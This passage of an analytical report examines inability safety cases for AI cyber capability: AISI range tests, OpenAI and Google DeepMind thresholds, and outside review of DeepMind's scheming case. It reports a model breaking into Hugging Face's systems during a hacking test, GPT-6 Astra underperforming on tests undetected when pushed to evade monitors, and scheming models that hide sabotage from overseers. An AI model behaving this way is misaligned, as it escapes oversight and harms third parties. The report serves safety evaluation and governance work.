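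Because the safeguards were disabled, the result is a poor guide to what a member of the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released with restrictions on high-risk cybersecurity help. But an inability claim should be tested with safeguards off, and a developer who pointed to the safeguards would be making a control argument.

Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the successes, because AISI had not used the range before and had planted no solution that could have leaked. Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% lower bound of 78% on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under these conditions, and eleven in eleven give 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower its bound to about 66%. This uncertainty about the rate matters little when deciding whether a model can succeed at all, because one genuine success shows that it can.

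Outside tests also suggest limits. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets, but its attacks on fully hardened targets failed. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Zero Energy did not require evading defenders, so the large difference between the two models on that range may overstate how much more dangerous GPT-6 Astra is to a well-guarded company. The NCSC similarly warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. It thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those without basic protections, but it expected such attacks to be detectable.

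These doubts limit what the successes prove, but they do not restore the claim that the Astra models cannot break into a company network unaided. That claim is false for networks like Zero Energy. For networks with active defenders, it would be unsupported even if the successes were set aside, because AISI has not tested the models against such a network and seen them fail. Irregular's failed attacks on hardened targets are some evidence for a narrower claim, but a critic can ask whether the models would have succeeded with a larger budget, better tools or more attempts. AISI judges that its own results support OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both Astra models.

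AISI plans to remove one of the doubts by giving the next version of Zero Energy two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. If the Astra models succeed from the inside but fail from the outside, the set-up error was important, and a developer would have a null result about breaking in and would have to show that a capable model would have succeeded. AISI also did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models help a human attacker, which a developer using the template has to estimate.

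## How developers have worded the claim

In July 2026 OpenAI ruled out a "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four weeks later it could not rule one out for its next model, and in September it gave GPT-6 Astra the rating that AISI's range results later supported. These ratings come from safety frameworks, in which companies set out the capabilities that would oblige them to add safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every Forum member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card with test results and a judgement about the framework's thresholds. These cards are the closest thing to an inability case that most developers produce, although readers often have to reconstruct the argument.

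### What counts as too capable

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber thresholds. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a High model. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and build working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many critical systems that are hardened against attack, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Critical models need safeguards even during development.

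Google DeepMind uses critical capability levels (CCLs). Under its February 2025 definition, a model reaches the main cyber CCL if it can help with high-impact attacks and cut an attacker's costs by "an order of magnitude or more". That September, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions to single out the most serious threats.

Anthropic had no equivalent threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 listed the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as something to investigate, but set no level at which stronger safeguards became compulsory. Its 2025 system cards reported hacking scores without a pass mark. Anthropic therefore had no formal claim to drop, and a reader could not tell what score would have changed its decision. Anthropic changed its approach in April 2026, when it cited a leap in hacking ability and gave Claude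 Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Restricting access and diverting requests are both parts of a control argument.

### OpenAI's path to High

OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o gave the model the lowest cyber rating. With ten attempts at each exercise, GPT-4o had solved 19% of the high-school-level exercises and 1% of the professional-level ones. Within months, Turtayev and colleagues got the same model to solve 79 of 85 exercises from another high-school set. The low rating may still have been right, but the high-school score was a poor measure of what GPT-4o could do.

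In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said that its "models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. The framework also lets OpenAI infer inability from null results. If a model's scores stay below preset marks, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, may conclude that the model is not High and recommend no further action. Yet OpenAI regards any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A lower bound can show that a model is below a threshold only with a further argument that the true level is not much higher. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account but sets no fixed margin for it.

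The wording changed over the following year:

| Model and date | OpenAI's position | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | does not reach High | no High cyber safeguards required |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | does not reach High | the same |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | cannot rule out High | High safeguards at release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | High, with Critical ruled out | stronger High safeguards |
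| Astra, 7 August 2026 | cannot rule out Critical | stricter controls during development |
| Astra, 1 September 2026 | meets Critical | further safeguards, then release |

The claim was weakening before OpenAI dropped it. OpenAI called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max "very capable" at cybersecurity and expected rapid progress to continue. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models had improved from 27% to 76% on capture-the-flag exercises between August and November. By then, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could be High. It still made the same claim for GPT-5.2-Codex, saying the model "does not reach High".

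In February 2026, OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model was High but could not rule it out, and therefore applied the safeguards. On the same day, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" in a post, stating as fact what OpenAI had left open in the system card. A month later, OpenAI extended the safeguards to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model to have them.

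### What "cannot rule out" changes

The two phrases place the burden of proof differently. If a company adds safeguards only when tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, someone has to prove that the model is dangerous. If the company adds them unless tests show that the model is below the threshold, it has to prove that the model lacks the capability.

Suppose a model fails its tests and the evaluators put the chance that it is still above the threshold at 18%, as in the earlier example with a miss rate of 0.5. Given the same scores, a company that adds extra safeguards only when the chance is more than 50% would release the model without them, while one that requires the chance to be below 5% would add them.

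Under the older wording, a claim that a model was below High could have the same practical result whether it was true or, in the terms of Assurance 2.0, unsupported. Since February 2026, OpenAI has treated an unsupported claim like a false one, so an open defeater is enough to trigger safeguards. With a miss rate of 0.05, for example, the remaining chance that the model is above the threshold is about 2%, and a company with the stricter rule would add no safeguards. A 19% chance of undetected sandbagging raises that figure to 9%, and this doubt alone would lead the company to add them.

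The change also gives developers a better reason to test well. Under the older rule, a weak test benefited the developer, because a capable model might fail it and avoid the safeguards. The newer rule removes that benefit, because a weak test leaves the doubt open and the developer has to pay for safeguards that might be unnecessary.

A developer can admit doubt more easily when doing so does not block a release. By February 2026 OpenAI had safeguards ready for a High model. Admitting doubt about the Critical level could stop work on a model, because the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Once OpenAI treats a model as High as a precaution, the case for release depends on whether the safeguards work, and attackers may find ways around them.

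### How OpenAI ruled out Critical for GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains the company's clearest inability argument. It covers three models: Sol, the cheaper Terra, and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treated all three as High, so the inability claim concerns only the Critical level.

The main evidence is a null result from an internal test called VulnLMP. Sol searched for flaws in widely used, hardened programs, including browsers, using software that ran many lines of investigation in parallel and a large amount of computing power. A separate system checked whether crashes mattered for security. Sol worked for days at a time and in some cases gained partial control of a program, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI judged that Sol had enough leads but was poor at deciding which ones to pursue further.

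This is a much better test than a set of puzzles with known answers, because the targets are real and OpenAI spent heavily on the attempts. It also tests roughly the ability that the first Critical condition describes. But a model is below Critical only if it meets neither condition, and OpenAI assigned no other test to that threshold. Finding a new flaw in a browser is different from planning and carrying out an attack on a company. However, the card states that Sol and Terra could not complete autonomous attacks on hardened targets, and AISI's range later gave stronger evidence of the same kind, since Sol never solved it.

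OpenAI reported that Sol produced no exploit of critical severity "in standard configurations" or, in its announcement of the model, "under the conditions tested". It also conceded in the announcement that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. OpenAI still claimed that Sol was below Critical, but gave this uncertainty as one reason for stronger safeguards and a phased release. Its account of VulnLMP gives neither the number of programs nor the number of runs, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on Sol's success rate.

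Sol's partial successes are also a reason for caution, because a model that has completed most stages of an exploit may need only modestly better elicitation to finish one. On one flaw where GPT-5.5 had only crashed the program, Sol gained some control.

For Terra and Luna, OpenAI relied on Sol's result. Both models are smaller than Sol and did worse on proxy tests such as capture-the-flag exercises, so OpenAI reasoned that they could not do anything Sol could not do. This inference is plausible for models from one family, but it depends on the side-claim that the easier exercises rank the models in the same order as the hard task would. All three conclusions also depend on one null result, so if Sol failed because of poor elicitation, the argument for Terra and Luna fails too.

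Irregular's outside tests give some reason to worry about elicitation. In July, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges on FrontierCyber, a benchmark of attacks on real software and hardware. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported Sol's result as 34 of 226. If Sol's score on the first 197 was unchanged, it solved 15 of the 29 added challenges, or 52%, compared with 10% before. Either the new challenges were far easier or the test setup had changed, such as the agent software or the number of attempts.

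### From doubt to a Critical rating

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

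The doubt led to monitoring, which OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, though the immediate reason was a separate incident in which another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update its framework again before it had any Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework.

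By 1 September OpenAI had moved from doubt to a positive finding, stating in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, but the flaws were old enough that Astra might have remembered them. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra's success rate was 31.5%, and it also found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

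The strongest evidence came from trials on real software, in which experts supervised Astra but could not suggest ideas. According to OpenAI, Astra could run up to 64 helper agents at once. It compromised a browser in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to compromise the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

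OpenAI does not describe a matching trial of Sol. Astra would have served as a positive control, so if Sol had failed with the same time and helpers, that would have been stronger evidence than the result from VulnLMP, a test that OpenAI retired that month.

OpenAI interpreted its Critical threshold cautiously for Astra. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, and the expert trials that OpenAI describes succeeded against two. Astra also solved none of Irregular's seven hardest challenges. A developer that wanted to stay below Critical could have cited both facts, but OpenAI reasonably gave more weight to the successes.

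### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind uses a margin to address a different doubt, that a model may improve between tests. Its "early warning evaluations" have an alert threshold below the critical level. An alert means that a model might reach that level before the next round of testing.

The earlier example suggests how large such a margin might be. Suppose the dangerous level is a time horizon of eight hours and the evaluators test every three months. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, it grows by a factor of 2^(3/8), or about 1.3, between tests, so the alert should sound at about 6.2 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI later estimated, the alert should sound at about 5.1 hours.

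This margin covers only growth over time. If better elicitation could also multiply the measured horizon by seven, as a larger token budget did in AISI's tests, the alert threshold should be about 44 minutes. Google DeepMind tries to reduce the risk of under-elicitation by giving the model agent software and other aids during the tests.

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, reached the cyber alert threshold, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, quotes Google's conclusion that the newer model "still does not reach the levels of uplift required for the CCL" (critical capability level). Google thus weakened its claim without dropping it. Before a model reaches the alert threshold, Google can cite its distance from the critical level as an argument for safety. Afterwards, Google needs other evidence that the model is still below that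 level.

A developer can respond to an alert in several ways. In its first framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind planned to pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests, if a model reached the evaluation threshold before the safeguards were ready. A more precise test may correct a false alarm, but a developer could also keep refining tests until the model passes one. It is safer to add safeguards when an alert occurs, and Google DeepMind says it applies mitigations before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it also added a new type of threshold in some areas, "tracked capability levels", alongside the critical ones.

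OpenAI applies safeguards when it has doubts about the present model. Google DeepMind starts preparing when it forecasts that a model may soon reach the critical level, while still claiming that the present model is below it. A developer could combine the two approaches by requiring safeguards whenever it cannot rule out that a model will cross the threshold before the next test.

### Evidence from real systems

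An attack or discovery involving a model outside the tests can directly rebut a claim of inability, but only if the claim is about that model and the ability it showed.

| Evidence | Model | Claim it rebuts | Claim it does not rebut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft and extortion, reported August 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | Claude gives criminals no useful help with intrusions | a formal rating, since Anthropic had no cyber threshold |
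| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | Claude, through Claude Code | attackers must do most of the technical work themselves | Claude cannot run a campaign without people |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | an unreleased OpenAI model, not Astra | only a model rated Critical can break into a real company's systems | GPT-5.6 Sol is below Critical |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, 5 December 2026 | unreleased Anthropic and OpenAI models | AI can find only known kinds of weakness | GPT-6 Sol and Luna are below Critical |

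In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish their data unless they paid. In November, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which it estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions.

OpenAI said that same month that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did not reach High. The espionage campaign does not rebut this, because it involved another company's model. But a campaign in which software carries out most of the work looks much like the removal of a bottleneck to scaling attacks. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as capable as the Claude model, the campaign is an undercutting defeater for OpenAI's rating, because scoring below the threshold may not have meant the model was below High in practice.

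The model that broke into Hugging Face, a third party, was taking a hacking test called ExploitGym at the time. Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical, so this other model had a lower rating or none. A model can therefore do real damage without being Critical. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its public products would have prevented the incident, but that belief supports a control argument and isn't evidence about what the model could do.

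*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reports that each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or the models, and they said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The statement therefore does not rebut any published rating. A mathematical weakness is not yet a working exploit, so it does not by itself show that either model meets OpenAI's Critical definition.

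It does undercut an assumption behind such ratings. OpenAI's tests for Critical check whether a model can find flaws in software, and a model could fail them all yet find a flaw in the mathematics the software uses. The template by Goemans and colleagues has no tests for novel attacks, but evaluators could now at least add tests in which a model studies encryption methods whose weaknesses only the evaluators know.

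### Releases that still depend on inability

OpenAI no longer claims that its newest small models are below High. Even GPT-5.6 Luna reached that level, and OpenAI treats GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High too. It now claims only that these two models are below Critical.

The evidence comes from automated tests. On the 20 recently disclosed flaws, GPT-6 Sol succeeded at most 5.5% of the time and GPT-6 Luna never did. On a set of 22 harder targets, the two models solved one each, while Astra solved ten. OpenAI found no clear improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. The Safety Advisory Group judged the evidence as a whole to be sufficient.

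Much of the argument is a chain of comparisons. GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 Sol had failed VulnLMP. The new scores also support the conclusion independently, because the gap to Astra is large. But GPT-6 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym when both used similar numbers of tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum score, 30.3% against 22.1%, by using substantially more tokens. A critic would ask how GPT-6 Sol would score if it used as many.

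Sandbagging is also a more serious doubt than it was in 2024. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform on tests without detection. Astra's cyber rating is already the highest, so this finding does not cast doubt on it. But if a future model of similar ability failed its tests, monitoring its written reasoning might not reveal that it had held back.

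Open-weight models need the strongest inability argument, because anyone can copy them, remove their safety training and keep using them. OpenAI's framework suggests fine-tuning a model during evaluation if its weights will be public. The company did this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as good at hacking exercises as they could make it. It still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the framework's High capability level.

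This is among the better-argued inability claims, since the researchers tested a version that an attacker might build and did not rely on refusals. Any error in the rating of o3 carries over to the comparison, however, and the result may not hold over time because it shows what OpenAI could draw out of the model in 2025. If OpenAI hosts a model on its own servers, it can respond to better elicitation by testing again and adding safeguards. It could not recall the copies of gpt-oss-120b if a new test showed that the model was dangerous, so the safety margin would have to cover every improvement anyone might make for as long as people keep the weights.

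Developers of stronger open models can less easily make such a claim. If open models trail the leading ones by four to six months, as AISI's work suggests, they matched GPT-5.3-Codex by about August 2026. OpenAI could not rule out High capability for that model. The developer of a comparable open model would presumably face the same doubt, but could not address it with safeguards on its own servers. The developer could still claim that its model is below Critical, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match Astra during 2027.

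### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists cyber offence among the risks that developers must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines this risk similarly, covering lower barriers for attackers as well as greater impact from their attacks. This definition is broader than OpenAI's Critical threshold, so a model can be below Critical and still pose a risk that the code requires OpenAI to address.

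The code calls for elicitation at least as good as the state of the art. Evaluators should match what realistic attackers could do and reduce the chance that a model deceives them or holds back. For an inability claim about an open-weight model, this seems to require fine-tuning, since attackers can fine-tune the model too. VulnLMP's large budgets fit the requirement well, but a developer that used only a few prompts and a short time limit would not meet it.

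Developers must also define in advance what level of risk they will accept and include a safety margin. The margin should allow for improvements after testing, weak elicitation and safeguards that attackers get around. The code does not specify how large it must be. OpenAI stated no margin in its argument that Sol was below Critical, even though Sol had completed several stages of an exploit. Google DeepMind's alert threshold provides a margin for growth in capability, but a developer would have to justify separately that the margin is large enough to cover weak elicitation.

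A developer may do less testing if a model is similar to or safer than one it has already assessed. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that would make it riskier. OpenAI reasoned similarly about Terra and Luna. GPT-6 Sol would be a harder case, because it scores higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym at some token budgets but not others.

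The code also requires developers to explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable and to describe foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The second requirement is close to asking for a list of defeaters. For GPT-6 Sol, one such condition might be that someone publishes a tool that lets a weaker model complete the exploits it now leaves unfinished.

Developers must normally have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model, as well as testing it themselves. They may go without if the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if they looked early for suitable evaluators and found none. In the second case they must allow for the extra uncertainty. Irregular has done outside testing for OpenAI, for example. Checking whether test results support the developer's conclusion is a broader task, because evaluators also need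 to see the argument and the assumptions behind it.

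## What outside reviewers found in a published inability case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026, six outside reviewers went claim by claim through a safety case that Google DeepMind had written for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro and listed the defeaters they found. The safety case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. It is relevant here because DeepMind's evidence, like the evidence in a cyber inability case, is that the model did badly on proxy tasks.

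### DeepMind's argument

DeepMind tested two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act against the wishes of one's overseers without their noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. The argument has two halves:

```
CLAIM: the model could not cause severe harm in this
|      deployment, even if it was misaligned
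|
+-- To cause severe harm, it would need BOTH
|   |
|   +-- stealth at the level of the best humans
|   |     reason: people under ordinary oversight
|   |     cannot cause severe harm
|   |
|   +-- basic situational awareness
|         evidence: expert consensus
|
+-- It lacks AT LEAST ONE of these
    |
    +-- it lacks the stealth
    |     evidence: scores on five proxy tasks,
    |     compared with people's scores
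    |
    +-- it lacks the awareness
          evidence: widespread failure on
          eleven proxy tasks
```

The first half of the published case is a theory about what severe harm requires, and the second is an inability argument of the kind in the cyber template. In one stealth task, the model has to delete the traces of something it should not have done. In most of the awareness tasks, it has to notice that it must change a configuration file to finish its work.

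### What the review involved

The reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, which came to about four person-months in total. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, then divided up the work and applied Assurance 2.0. They used published documents and did not test the model. DeepMind clarified what it meant by the top claim before the review started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

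Many of the final criticisms had already come up when the reviewers first read the case separately, so a much shorter review might have found most of them. The reviewers say that with closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of spending time reconstructing it.

None of the reviewers worked for DeepMind, but they were not neutral about method. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, co-invented Assurance 2.0, and some of the complaints are about departures from its rules. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter a developer's bias towards its own product. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had published it as research. If it was research, the lack of supporting documents such as a list of hazards is a smaller fault, but the gaps in the argument remain.

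The reviewers listed twenty defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind still expected its case to hold for the near future, but did not explain why those ten were small enough to accept. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, the top claim was therefore unsupported even before the review. The published review includes no reply from DeepMind to the other ten defeaters.

### Both abilities, or either one

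The "at least one" in the second half makes the case easier to prove. Suppose evaluators are 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and that the two doubts are independent. Their confidence that it lacks at least one is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96%.

Two of the defeaters are objections to this step. A model that is stealthy but unaware could still cause harm if somebody puts the relevant information in its prompt. A model that is aware but not stealthy might persuade staff to relax their oversight, or act openly with their approval. If either ability is enough to cause harm, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both, and confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

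The reviewers recommend replacing the "or" with an "and", but the "or" is logically fine if severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. Their two examples are rebutting defeaters of the earlier claim that it does. An "and" would need a new claim, that severe harm requires at least one of these abilities, and one of the reviewers' own scenarios counts against it. In that scenario, which requires neither ability, a coding agent with too much access changes some server settings, a colleague approves the change, and the cloud service fails for hospitals and airlines.

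Even the 96% may be too high, because the two doubts can have a common cause. If the 20% doubt in each branch is about whether the model was sandbagging, a model that was would have failed both sets of tasks on purpose, so confidence would stay at 80%.

The same problem arises in hacking. Even if an attack requires both finding a flaw and exploiting it, a developer cannot rule out attacks by showing only that its model cannot exploit flaws. A person can supply the missing skill, just as a prompt can supply the missing awareness. The template by Goemans and colleagues avoids this mistake by requiring the model to stay below the threshold for both finding and exploiting flaws.

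### Did the counter-examples work?

DeepMind's case does not define "severe harm". In a separate paper, its researchers had described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore adapted a definition from a New York law and a British government risk scale: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

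DeepMind's argument assumes that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so the reviewers then looked for cases in which they had. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases the faulty software got past ordinary checks without anyone needing to hide it.

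Knight Capital fails as a counter-example because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers' own definition requires. CrowdStrike almost certainly qualifies. The reviewers put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. The headline of the article they cite gives a maximum, "up to £2.3bn", but that figure covers only Britain and the outage was worldwide. One real case refutes a claim that something cannot happen, so the premise is false as DeepMind worded it.

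The CrowdStrike accident is weaker evidence against the argument about scheming, since nobody at CrowdStrike was trying to crash computers. DeepMind had reasoned that oversight stops all but the most skilled people from deliberate sabotage. The accident shows that a destructive change can pass the usual checks, and a scheming model might disguise sabotage as a similar mistake. But most faulty updates do little harm. A saboteur would have to find one that passes the checks and does enormous damage, and a single accident does not show how much skill that takes. The reviewers rightly say only that the examples weaken the inference.

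An appendix mentions a better example only in passing. At the French bank Société Générale, a trader hid unauthorised bets that had cost the bank billions of euros by early 2008. His actions were covert and the loss was large enough, so the remaining dispute would be over whether he was as good at hiding as the best humans. The reviewers deny that he was.

The CrowdStrike example also counts more heavily against DeepMind's top claim, which covers severe harm of any kind, not only harm from scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose the broad wording because it believed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. They recommend narrowing the claim.

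These incidents are weak evidence about hacking, because a criminal who uses a model has no employer checking the work. But the same method still applies. For example, a developer who claims that serious damage requires a new kind of exploit should look for attackers who caused it without one, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported many such attacks since September. The missing definition also has a parallel, because Goemans and colleagues leave it to someone else to define "unacceptable" cyber risk.

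### Which system is the claim about?

DeepMind's top claim concerns "AI model X in deployment Y". The reviewers could not tell whether X meant the language model alone or the model with its memory, tools and agent software. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The reviewers drew up their own description of the system, with eleven components, including the agent software, the stored memory, the monitors and the people who approve changes. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model. The other components can supply an ability the model lacks. Stored memory can carry facts about the monitoring from one session to the next, so a model that seems unaware of the monitoring in a single session may gradually become aware of it. Agent software can divide a harmful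 job into steps that each look innocent, so the model needs less stealth of its own.

This undercutting defeater is even stronger against a claim that a model can't hack. DeepMind could have specified the rest of its system, because DeepMind or its parent company runs it. In a cyberattack, though, the attacker chooses the tools, memory and agent software, and may choose ones that did not exist when the evaluators ran their tests.

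### How much the failed tasks proved

Two of the reviewers weighed DeepMind's test results with the comparison behind Good's measure, and found the exercise more useful than its outputs. They decided against publishing numbers, because the probabilities were highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tasks measured the right thing. They used verbal grades instead:

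| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are a good proxy for the ability | moderate support | weak support |
| The model did badly on the tasks | moderate support | moderate support |
| The model lacks the ability | weak support | weak support |

Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on the same discovery about a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tasks, they considered only two meaningful evidence for DeepMind's claim and two others weak evidence against it. In one of the two tasks that counted against the claim, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection.

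Another stealth task required a long plan. A model that is good at hiding might still fail it by planning badly, so the failure is poor evidence about stealth. This matters less for hacking if the claim is that a model cannot complete an attack on its own, because it makes no difference whether the model fails through bad planning or ignorance of software. The cause of failure does matter when a person does the planning and the model only has to write the exploit.

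Sandbagging is also a worse problem for DeepMind than for a developer arguing that its model lacks cyber capability, because a model with situational awareness could recognise a test of situational awareness and fail it on purpose. Skill at hacking does not in itself help a model recognise a test, though a very skilled model might tamper with the scoring software. DeepMind had acknowledged sandbagging as a limitation but, according to the reviewers, did nothing to rule it out.

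The reviewers' broadest objection is that tests of a model's behaviour can never be enough on their own for a highly critical system. Engineers typically have to show that such a system has a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the formula used earlier for the test networks, the model would have to fail about three billion consecutive attempts to put a 95% upper bound that low on its chance of success, which is far more than any cyber evaluation could run. A developer may need that much certainty to claim that its model cannot help to shut down a power grid, but perhaps not to claim only that it cannot break into an ordinary company's network.

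### A customer tries to use the case

In August, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reworked DeepMind's argument in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. Barrett led the April review and Bloomfield took part in it, so this is not an independent second opinion. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants to use a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5, and its safety team hopes to rely on DeepMind's case as a carmaker relies on a supplier's safety documents for a part.

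The attempt failed for several reasons. DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight, but a customer buys only the model, without that oversight. The argument depends so much on the oversight that Barrett and colleagues consider it arguably a control case rather than an inability case. The definition of harm was also far too lenient for RobotCorp, which wanted to prevent any death and any loss above $10 million, a hundredth of the $1 billion in the April review. The open defeaters also remained.

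The team kept the inability argument as one of three branches and added two new ones, one based on physical limits on the robots and the other on checks of the agent's code before it enters the product. They then listed 18 defeaters of the new case. Eleven targeted the inability branch, and none of those had been resolved. The team concluded there was "a strong case for removing" the branch.

Sandbagging is one example of why the other branches looked better. If the model hid its abilities during tests, the inability branch fails, but the code checks still work because they examine what the agent wrote and do not depend on its test scores.

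The comparison is somewhat unfair to the inability branch, which had already been through a three-month review, while the control branches were new. The evidence for the control branches does not exist yet. The team marked many items "to be gathered", and nobody has shown that the control argument would succeed either. The team also eventually changed the decision facing RobotCorp's head of product development, from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for work on the controls.

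A company that hosts a model on its own servers could make the same switch for hacking, but the developer of an open-weight model could not, and has few other arguments if the inability branch fails.

Barrett and colleagues say that a genuine inability argument, one that makes no assumptions about oversight, would be very useful to customers. But they doubt that such an argument will remain possible for the most capable models, and they cite the break-in at Hugging Face as a sign of what those models can do.

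### A standard form for doubts

The two lists record doubts in different ways. The April list often suggests a remedy, while the August table adds a status and a severity. In June, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, had proposed a standard form. They drew 16 requirements from 46 papers and arranged them under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. The example below is invented and fills in part of a card for a doubt about a hacking test:

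| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | open |
| What is in doubt? | the claim that the evaluators tried hard enough: agents ran out of tokens at 2.5 million per attempt |
| Why does it matter? | the claim assumes that attackers will not pay for longer runs |
| Who raised it? | an evaluator who builds agent software |
| When should someone look again? | when tokens become much cheaper |
| Where does it apply? | tasks that take an expert more than two hours |
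| How can the developer respond? | repeat the test with 50 million tokens |
| What risk remains? | attackers with larger budgets |

The "when" field would be especially useful in a cyber case because many doubts about elicitation are small on the day of release and grow later, and the card records what to watch for. The card also discourages vague entries. Gohar and colleagues complain that many published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work." The simulated panel's "Cyber risks may outpace monitoring" is only slightly more specific, and anyone filling in a card for it would have to say which risks and how fast.

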